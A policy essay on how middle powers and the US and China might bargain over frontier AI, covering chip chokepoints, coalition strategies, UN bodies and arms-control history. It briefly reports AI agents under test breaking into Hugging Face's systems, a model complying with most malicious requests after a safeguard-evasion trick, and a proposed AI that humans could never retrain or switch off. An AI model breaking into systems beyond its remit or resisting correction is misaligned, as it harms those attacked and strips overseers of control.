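The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). China has been unable to buy one since 2019. It had its own prototype by December 2025, but ORF Middle East's *ASML bottleneck* notes that the machine was not yet commercially viable. The United States might build its own sooner, since an ASML subsidiary in San Diego makes the light source, but it would still need mirrors that only Germany's Zeiss produces. The Dutch would also struggle to limit an embargo to the United States. ASML's largest customer is TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, so depriving Nvidia of chips would mean cutting off Taiwan.

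Taiwan could do more damage sooner. TSMC's first factory in Arizona took nearly four years to go from groundbreaking to large-scale production, and the United States would need many more like it. But Taiwan relies on American weapons and support against China, so it is the supplier least able to make threats. Korea's position is weaker because the American company Micron makes the same kind of memory.

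Japan has tried withholding materials, though not from the United States. In July 2019 it tightened export controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. The chipmakers used their stocks, found other sellers and developed local suppliers, and their factories kept running. Japan lifted the controls in 2023.

An embargo on chips would slow the growth of the leader's compute without taking away the chips it already has. If American compute would otherwise double every year, a complete two-year embargo would leave the United States with a quarter of what it would have had, but no less than it has today. That much compute might be enough to run an intelligence explosion if AI could already do most AI research.

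American retaliation could work much faster. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its best models, and Europeans lost access for nearly three weeks (Casteels, 2026, *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*). If a country's hospitals and ministries depended on American AI, another cut-off would disrupt them the same day.

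Alliances might matter most if the leading state were trying to neutralise a rival's nuclear forces. The American missile-warning network uses radars in Britain and Greenland, and American aircraft that hunt submarines fly from Japan. Better software could not quickly make up for losing those sites.

### What the Dutch got for their monopoly

From 2022 to 2024, the United States pressed the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling China some of its older chipmaking machines. Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints* uses interviews with former senior officials from both countries to find out whether ASML's monopoly gave the Dutch any leverage. Washington could have blocked the sales itself under the foreign direct product rule, which lets it control goods made abroad with American technology. Several former American officials thought they should have acted faster. They had held back mainly to preserve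 the alliance, and none mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

Dylan concludes that controlling a supply gives real leverage over a stronger state only if that state cannot easily replace the supply, would lose more than the supplier from a cut-off, and cannot break the supplier by escalating. The Dutch company ASML is very hard to replace, but an embargo could ruin it. guywj, in *The Limits of Leverage*, adds that the Netherlands depends on the United States for financial infrastructure, cloud computing and defence.

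The case shows what the Dutch would risk over one company's exports, and they would probably risk more to avoid permanent domination. Still, a newer dispute has gone much the same way. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would give allies 150 days to copy American limits on selling and servicing chipmaking tools in China, after which Washington would apply its own. China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue last year. The Dutch foreign ministry called such measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The Hague Insider's *Netherlands draws red line over US MATCH Act* (2026) describes the Dutch position as one of the government's strongest warnings yet. But by Casteels's account, the Dutch sent a trade delegation over the summer to lobby against the bill and had not threatened to withhold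 anything.

In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj suggests that middle powers pool their supplies and bargain together for access to frontier AI. Such a coalition would have an advantage over an oil cartel because its members supply different goods. When one oil exporter breaks an embargo, its oil replaces what the others withhold, but Japanese chemicals cannot replace Dutch machines, so the United States would have to win over every essential supplier. If each of four suppliers independently had only a 20 per cent chance of resisting American pressure, the chance that at least one resisted would be 59 per cent (1 − 0.8⁴). In practice, the last holdout would face all the retaliation alone, and its resolve would probably weaken as the others gave in, so the members would need to agree beforehand to share the losses.

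### Four strategies

**US allies could support the United States in return for guarantees.** Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, proposes this in *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?* He expects American companies to build superintelligence, but thinks the United States needs its allies to be sure of beating China. He argues that the allies should demand frontier AI on the same commercial terms American companies get, and comparable access for their armed forces. They might then keep much of the wealth from AI, because AI creates value only in combination with factories, workers and know-how, most of which are outside the United States.

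If Washington refused, the allies would threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Later they would ask for kill switches on American data centres, so that the United States could not drop them once it no longer needed their help. They would also press for a superintelligence designed to refuse orders to crush them. Davidson admits that this design would be binding only if Americans could never retrain, replace or switch off the AI, which would mean permanently handing it military and political power.

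The threat to turn to China is plausible for some European countries, but hardly for Taiwan, Japan or South Korea, which see China as a danger. One reader of the plan feared that encouraging middle powers to play the United States and China against each other would lead to chaos. A bigger problem for preventing dominance is that the allies would help widen the American lead first and get their strongest protections last, when they had the least to bargain with.

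**A coalition of democracies that pools compute.** In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) want the United States to lead a loose network of democracies that build data centres across their territories and jointly control the supply chain. They argue that America cannot build all the data centres at home because power is short and local opposition is growing. Relying on the Gulf states would be risky, since Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026. The partners could tax and regulate the data centres they hosted. They also argue that a clear democratic lead would reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety.

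They compare hosting compute to membership of the oil exporters' group OPEC, and think even a single-digit share of the world's supply would give a host influence if it could credibly threaten to switch that share off. That seems too hopeful. The European Union has less than 5 per cent of high-performance AI compute. If the world total is growing as fast as the capacity of the largest data centre, which has doubled every seven months, growth would make up a 5 per cent loss in about 16 days.

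New sites would also open late. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the time from approval to first operation for a large data centre is 24 months in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. A German project approved today would start running in mid-2030.

**A joint demand for limits.** *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a treaty that middle powers could start without either superpower. It describes the usual alternative as a "Vassal's Wager", in which a country backs one superpower and hopes the winner respects its independence. Treaty members would restrict trade in AI hardware, software and services with states outside the treaty's inspection system. They would agree on penalties in advance, from tighter export controls to full economic isolation, and impose them together as a state crossed each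 red line. In extreme cases, members could treat dangerous AI research as an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

The treaty would take effect once its members had 20 per cent of both world output and world population, so that no country would face retaliation almost alone. The population condition is much harder to meet. The European Union, Japan, Britain, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have about 30 per cent of world output but only about 9 per cent of its people. To reach 20 per cent, they would need India or a large group of other developing countries to join.

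This is the only one of the four strategies designed to stop both superpowers. It is also the most demanding for its members, since Washington could offer each of them a separate deal to leave. According to the proposal, economic isolation may not be enough once a superpower believes that total victory is close. The coalition would therefore have to form before most potential members felt threatened enough to join.

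**Independent AI.** Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, estimates that a group of allied democracies could build its own frontier models for about $500 billion over four years. In the interview *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, he also says this probably won't happen, because governments would have to borrow for a venture with no business case while facing American pressure and opposition at home. His estimate works out to $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of the $670 billion that Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the biggest American technology companies to spend on computing this year.

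Going it alone would be harder still, and Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) calls full autonomy unrealistic. It recommends specialising in one part of the supply chain, aligning with a superpower, sharing resources with other countries, or hedging between suppliers. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) propose that middle powers compete at using frontier AI in their governments and economies. That could make them richer, but they would still depend on whoever supplied the models.

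| Strategy | Effect on dominance | What middle powers gain |
|---|---|---|
| Support for guarantees | Widens the American lead, and limits its use only if the kill switches or the AI's design hold | Access to frontier AI, and perhaps protection |
| Pooled compute | Widens the lead of a group that the United States heads | Income and some influence over rules |
| Joint demand for limits | Prevents dominance if the pressure works | Independence from both superpowers |
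| Joint frontier models | Prevents dominance only if the group keeps up, and adds another racer | Models that no superpower can switch off |

### Two dominant powers instead of one

A deal between Washington and Beijing could end their race but leave them dominant over every other country. The two countries have about 90 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to UN figures quoted in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Under MIRI's draft treaty, proposed by Scher and colleagues, only members could own or run AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. Other countries would either join and accept limits that only Washington and Beijing could relax, or stay out and lose their large data centres.

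Other countries would be safer with two dominant powers than with one while the two remained rivals, because each would want allies. The rivalry would not protect them on matters where the two agreed, such as dividing the world into spheres of influence. If one of the two later fell behind, no third state would be strong enough to restrain the other.

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made a similar division. Five states kept their nuclear weapons, and the others received a right to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five would work towards disarmament. All five still have nuclear weapons. Nearly every country joined the treaty, but India rejected it as discriminatory and built its own bomb. Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on its soil in the 1990s in return for assurances about its borders, and Russia later invaded it.

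A wider AI treaty would therefore need to offer benefits that the two powers could not easily take back:

- Working copies of approved models in data centres on members' own soil, so that nobody could cut off access from abroad.
- A vote on when to raise the limits.
- Inspectors from other countries at American and Chinese sites.
- A share of the gains that members receive from the start, in place of a promise to pay later.

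Middle powers could plausibly win such terms, because the treaty would not work without their cooperation. Inspectors would have to count chips as they left the factory, and most of the important factories are in Taiwan. The Dutch, Japanese and South Korean governments would have to keep equipment from reaching hidden chip plants. American rules could compel some of this cooperation, but inspectors would need the host country's consent. Refusing to join a monitoring system is also a more believable threat than an embargo, because it would not cost the Dutch equipment maker ASML any sales.

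### What the UN's AI bodies can do

The UN has two general bodies for AI, a scientific panel and an annual meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) limits both to civilian AI. The panel's 40 independent experts, no more than two of any nationality, publish one report a year and shorter briefs, which may inform policy but not prescribe it. The Dialogue brings governments, companies and others together for up to two days. Neither body can make binding rules, inspect a data centre or demand a company's records.

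In its preliminary report, released on 1 July 2026, the panel warned that it may be too late to act by the time evidence about AI is clear, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). In September the panel assessed an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security.

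The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United States sent a White House adviser. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations beforehand, governments put help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. They also describe two competing groupings. Twenty-nine countries have signed an agreement to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organization, and the American supply-chain initiative Pax Silica has 24 signatories, including the Netherlands.

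The Dialogue looks unsuited to negotiating an off-ramp, because it cannot discuss military AI and the leading state takes little part. The General Assembly could still adopt a treaty that others had drafted, as it did with the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996 after India blocked it at a smaller conference in Geneva. That treaty has never entered into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it.

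The panel could be more useful, especially to a treaty that takes effect only when agreed danger signs appear. Governments would need someone other than the leader to judge whether they had, and the panel assessed the OpenAI incident within months. But it would need the kind of access to confidential company data that METR had at Anthropic.

The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must seek "common understandings" among governments on priorities for international AI governance, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Their work will feed into a UN review in September 2027, when the General Assembly can decide whether to continue the Dialogue and the UN's scientific panel on AI, and could give the panel stronger powers.

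## Would the leading state agree while it is ahead?

Most off-ramps need the consent of the leading state, which in late 2026 is the United States. Many influential Americans want to extend the lead first and negotiate later, if at all.

### The argument for getting further ahead

In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that any government worried enough about superintelligence to sign one would also see that if it fell a few months behind, it might never catch up. Each side would be tempted to cheat and would expect the other to cheat. He contrasts this with the nuclear agreements of the 1980s, which left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so a secret crash programme by one could not have overwhelmed the other. An AI treaty would lack that protection if a few months of secret work could bring dominance.

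Aschenbrenner would prefer a coalition of democracies to be about two years ahead, so that it could use part of its lead for safety, for example by pausing for six months during an intelligence explosion. That pause would reduce a 24-month lead to 18 months, and the seven-month average lead of 2023 to 2025 to one month. A coalition with a two-month lead would end up four months behind. Under his proposal, the United States would offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI, and in return the United States would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs.

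Anthropic makes a similar case for a lead of 12 to 24 months. It argues that when American and Chinese companies are level, they rush out new models with less testing, and governments hesitate to regulate them. It also thinks Chinese developers take fewer precautions. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results. When American government testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, and American models with 8 per cent. Anthropic supports safety talks with China, but expects them to go best when the United States has a large advantage.

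Anthropic says the competition has no finish line. Yet in its favoured scenario for 2028, the American lead is still growing, because better models attract allies and customers who help extend that lead. If this cycle continued long enough, it could entrench the lead without anyone planning a conquest.

The strongest opposition to a treaty comes from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China would want a treaty because American courts would enforce the rules on American companies while the Communist Party ignored them at home, and because China, being behind, would gain by slowing everyone else down. They cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's record of breaking arms agreements. They want the United States to deny China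 chips, software and talent, and to develop AI as fast as possible.

Their second reason depends on the first. If both countries obeyed a cap on training, China would stay behind, so it would gain from slowing others only if it cheated or if the treaty let it catch up. The historical examples are also weaker than they look. As Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge, other governments knew about Germany's violations and chose not to act, so enforcement failed, not detection. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme, but it also dismantled its forbidden radar at Krasnoyarsk after American intelligence found it. Both examples support checking for cheating early and agreeing on penalties beforehand, but they don't show that every treaty fails.

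### What could go wrong with a lead

The racing model by Armstrong and colleagues supports part of Anthropic's argument. When the teams in the model know each other's capabilities, doubling the lead improves safety as much as halving the enmity between them. But a policy that doubles both the lead and the enmity leaves safety unchanged. A state that cuts off a rival's supply of chips and announces that it intends to win could easily increase the enmity.

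A national lead also doesn't slow the race between a country's own companies. OpenAI soon matched Anthropic's Mythos in cyber capabilities, so either company would have had a close competitor even if China had been two years behind. A long lead over China would give more time for safety work only if the American government made its own companies slow down together. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the UN Security Council in September that his company had slowed its development before and would do so again. The same week, President Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. His statements suggest that the government isn't preparing to use its lead to improve safety.

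Theft could also erase the lead. Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that China could easily infiltrate American laboratories and steal their methods, or even the weights of an AI that does AI research. If thieves had a 20 per cent chance of succeeding each year, the chance of at least one theft in two years would be 36 per cent. China would still have fewer chips, but Aschenbrenner fears that it might overtake the United States by taking fewer precautions.

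The plan's biggest weakness is the timing of its offer. Aschenbrenner would wait until China knows it can't win, when the commitment problem would be at its worst and China might already have attacked. He accepts that "the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous", at least at first, and hopes that the offer would prevent a last-ditch attack. An American promise would not be enough to do that, but the offer might work if China could verify that the United States had given up something it couldn't take back.

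Aschenbrenner's precedent is the nuclear non-proliferation system, in which the United States helped other countries with peaceful nuclear technology while its military power stood behind the rules. Dodge and Hochberg, who also want an American lead, draw the opposite lesson, because technology and trained staff shared under President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme sometimes ended up in weapons programmes. A bigger problem here is that American power helped keep many smaller countries from building bombs but didn't stop the Soviet Union, the main rival. Washington and Moscow later drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty together.

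### Does Plan A give away too much?

Plan A's decade-long slowdown would require the leading state to agree much earlier. Friedman argues that the plan attracts China by offering what Washington would refuse to give: American algorithms, time for Chinese companies to catch up, and a place near the frontier. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment. Better verification can't resolve this dispute, because it is about who gains from the agreement.

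The plan is presented as a recommendation and, by Friedman's account, estimates a 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously weakened within ten years. It predicts that Chinese leaders will become more interested once they understand what superintelligence could do. Friedman finds this patronising, because Chinese leaders might understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that they control themselves.

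The concessions are smaller than Friedman suggests. In the plan's scenario, the United States would give up most of its lead in models but still have far more compute than China in 2040, especially in protected reserves. An American president might accept that trade if they thought the models would leak anyway, or that an uncontrolled race had a substantial chance of ending in disaster. Neither Trump nor Bessent has publicly said anything close to that, so Friedman is probably right about the present administration.

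Friedman also thinks the plan requires each government to behave like the other. The American president would have to command private companies and reorganise their data centres within a few years, which is easier in China. The Chinese Communist Party would have to accept independent audits and radical openness, which are easier in America. Friedman would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side could reverse, and have outsiders settle disputes. That is more realistic, but one state's lead could become decisive before the process is complete.

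### When past leaders accepted limits

States that were ahead have accepted limits before, for several different reasons.

| Limit | Who was ahead | Why the leader accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Britain, with the United States building fast enough to pass it | Neither wanted to pay for the race |
| Partial ban on nuclear tests, 1963 | The United States | American officials expected the ban to prolong their lead |
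| American renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 | The United States had an advanced programme | It had nuclear weapons, and germ weapons could help weaker states more |
| SALT I limit on missile launchers, 1972 | The Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in numbers of long-range land-based missiles | Soviet numbers were still growing and American ones were not |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | The United States, in technology | Many Americans doubted that missile defences would work or be worth the cost |

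The naval treaty is the best example of a leader making the first concession. On the opening day of the conference, in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, offered to scrap 30 large warships, some of them still under construction. The powers signed less than three months later. Japan accepted three-fifths of the American and British tonnage, but later resented the ratio and let the treaty lapse at the end of 1936. Aschenbrenner cites that period as evidence that disarmament is unstable when technology is changing quickly. Japan's experience also suggests that a laggard may accept an inferior position for a while but not permanently.

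The strategic arms talks that began in 1969 are the closest parallel to talks between the United States and China about AI. When President Johnson proposed a freeze on long-range nuclear forces in 1964, the United States had more than 800 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union about 200. The Soviet Union rejected a freeze that would have held it to a quarter of the American number. By the time the two sides met in Helsinki in November 1969, each had about a thousand. They signed SALT I in May 1972.

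The two sides therefore had equal numbers of missiles, or parity, before they reached an agreement. But Coe and Vaynman credit the agreement to satellite monitoring, which improved over the same years, so we can't tell from this case alone which mattered more. Both probably helped, since monitoring lets each side trust the numbers but doesn't make an unequal bargain attractive.

During the SALT I negotiations, the United States had more bombers than the Soviet Union and was ahead in fitting several independently aimed warheads to one missile. SALT I did not limit those warheads, because neither side would accept the other's terms and the United States wanted to keep its advantage. The Soviet Union began deploying its own about five years after the Americans did, on larger missiles that could carry more of them. Henry Kissinger, who had led much of the American diplomacy, said in 1974 that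 he wished he had thought through the consequences more carefully. This episode is the strongest historical warning against keeping an AI lead out of any agreement, although AI that improves itself might give rivals less time to catch up.

SALT I depended on parity in the sense that each side could destroy the other, whatever its exact number of warheads. China's nuclear weapons already give it a version of this parity with the United States. An AI agreement may therefore be possible even while Chinese models are months behind, as long as AI hasn't put China's deterrent in doubt. That would weaken China's bargaining position and give it more reason to panic.

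The United States has less reason to limit AI than it had to limit missiles in 1972, when it agreed to limit types that the Soviet Union was building faster. In AI, the United States has far more chips and is adding them quickly, so it has less to fear from open competition. Its best reasons to sign an agreement would be fear of an accident, fear of theft or a belief that its lead won't last.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

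The two governments have held several rounds of talks on AI since 2024, but neither has published a signed agreement on AI from any of them. It therefore helps to separate what both announced from what only one side described.

| Meeting | What both governments announced | What one side described |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | That talks took place | Nothing that amounted to an agreement |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | No further AI limits |
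| Beijing, May 2026 | A governmental dialogue on AI | A protocol to keep powerful models from non-state groups, according to Bessent |
| Washington, September 2026 | Regular talks and a channel for AI incidents | A shared decision to call AI "super intelligence", according to the White House |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | A general wish to keep AI safe, without specific measures | Human involvement in major military decisions, according to Bessent |

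The Geneva talks went badly partly because the two delegations had come to discuss different things. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) warn that this could happen again. Before the new dialogue started, there were rumours that China might send Cai Qi, one of the Communist Party's most senior leaders. MacCarthy and Schonander thought his presence would make a technical exchange political unless both sides also brought experts.

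Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng held the first new round in New York in September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchange as part of consultations on economics and trade. Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Days later, during Xi's state visit, the governments announced the dialogue and the incident channel.

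The White House and Chinese announcements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), nearly match. The main difference is that the White House promised the next round "by November" and China "in November". The Chinese version also kept the ordinary term AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

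Some people have compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, nearly nine years before SALT I. The AI channel could prevent a misunderstanding, for example if an AI agent escaped from a company's test and broke into the other country's computers. But the channel wouldn't limit either country's lead, and neither government would have to use it to report that it was close to an intelligence explosion.

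The Shenzhen meeting has produced little new in writing from the two governments. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports a plan to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" in the whole relationship and Xi's call for more coordination on AI safety. It doesn't mention the round of AI talks due that month. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders discussed superintelligence without defining it. On the same trip, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

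### What Beijing says it wants

Chinese officials have been warmer than Trump about cooperation. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports their public response to the September agreement, and Xi has repeatedly said that AI must stay under human control. But he also used the September visit to press for looser chip controls, which Roytburg describes as one of his top requests. None of these official positions includes an offer to cap Chinese models.

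Mythos, the Anthropic model that found thousands of software flaws, seems to have changed some minds in Beijing. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the analyst Lizzi Lee says that Chinese officials first suspected American hype or an excuse to restrict access. They then worried that American companies could build powerful cyber tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese networks exposed. That gave the officials a reason to discuss misuse and crisis communication. Lee adds that Beijing sees AI agents as a chance to leap ahead, so it will probably both write more rules and develop agents faster.

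This is modest evidence for Anthropic's view that a lead makes China willing to negotiate. The resulting talks cover hackers and accidents, which both governments already wanted to prevent. China hasn't offered to accept American leadership, and the same fear gives it a reason to build its own Mythos.

Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that China is also taking safety more seriously than in 2024. The Shanghai AI Lab has developed tests for extreme risks, and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said its results were similar to his own company's. This is somewhat at odds with Anthropic's portrayal of Chinese laboratories as careless, though one good laboratory doesn't show that the others have caught up.

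### Trading chips for safety

The most obvious bargain is for the United States to relax its chip controls in return for Chinese commitments on AI safety. Singer opposes it. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, explains that commitments made in exchange for concessions might achieve little, because safety work needs sustained effort on changing problems and a government that did it only as a favour would probably do it badly.

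Sheehan instead proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own AI safer for its own reasons and shares some of its methods. He suggests that if a technique made models 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, it would be worth giving even to an adversary. MacCarthy and Schonander also want regular technical exchanges without bargaining, and would handle chip controls separately.

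Their objection is convincing for testing methods and safety culture, which outsiders can't easily check, but less so for limits on things inspectors could count. If China shut down a declared data centre or admitted inspectors, its motives would matter much less. Friedman includes conditional relief from export controls among the useful first steps. A lagging state has little reason to give up its chance of catching up without getting something in return.

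A limited trade would not erase the American lead. Epoch AI estimates that the United States had about eight times as much compute as China at the end of 2025. Nvidia's H200 chip has roughly the same computing speed as the H100 but more memory. If the United States sold China another 500,000 H200s, China's total would rise by a quarter from about 2 million H100-equivalents, and the United States would still have about 6.4 times as much compute.

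Offering China chips might win fewer concessions than Washington expects. The Trump administration approved sales of H200s to China, but Beijing held them up because some officials feared dependence on American technology. In November, Bessent described "a paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne. Beijing's reluctance may not last, because Chinese companies want the computing power. But Beijing may care more about getting better chips or ending the export controls.

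Chips are also hard to take back after a sale, while either side can break a safety promise in a day. Renting China time on chips in other countries would be easier to reverse, because the host could cut off access if inspectors found a violation. But the US rule that took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting restricts this kind of rental. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

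### Getting an agreement through Washington

Trump could set up talks, open an incident channel or make a political promise without congressional approval. A formal treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all 100 vote. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterms and take control in January 2027, but a treaty would still need many Republican votes. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who expect the changing politics in Washington and the new chip restrictions to test the truce with China.

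A few past cases suggest that Trump could get a treaty approved more easily than a Democratic successor could, if he wanted one, even with a Democratic Senate. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2 under Richard Nixon and the INF Treaty by 93 to 5 under Ronald Reagan, both times with a Democratic majority. Democratic presidents have had more trouble. Jimmy Carter gave up on getting SALT II approved after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the Senate rejected Bill Clinton's nuclear test ban treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. New START passed by 71 to 26 in 2010, with 13 Republicans in favour, but more than eight months after Barack Obama signed it.

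Congress can also approve an agreement by passing a law, which needs ordinary majorities in both houses and the president's signature. It approved SALT I's limits on missile launchers this way in 1972. American politicians thought the Soviet Union had the better deal, and Senator Henry Jackson added a demand that any future treaty give the United States equal numbers. They would probably be even less willing to approve an AI treaty that let China catch up.

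A law might be necessary in any case. American AI companies and data centres are privately owned, and a cap on training runs would probably lead to lawsuits if it rested only on a president's order. Friedman notes that Congress, the courts, government agencies and the states would all have some say.

Easing chip controls would meet resistance too. In January 2026, according to Anthropic, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips abroad, well over the two-thirds needed to override a veto. The Senate had not passed the bill by May. If Trump offered Beijing chips in return for inspections, Congress might try to forbid the sales.

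China would want to know whether the next president would honour the deal. A new president abandoned the Iran agreement, which was not a treaty, but presidents can also withdraw from treaties, as George W. Bush did from the ABM Treaty. A law that limited American companies directly would be harder to undo, because Congress would have to repeal it. The negotiations alone could outlast Trump's term. SALT I took two and a half years, and talks that began now and moved at the same speed would finish in mid-2029, a few months after his successor takes office.
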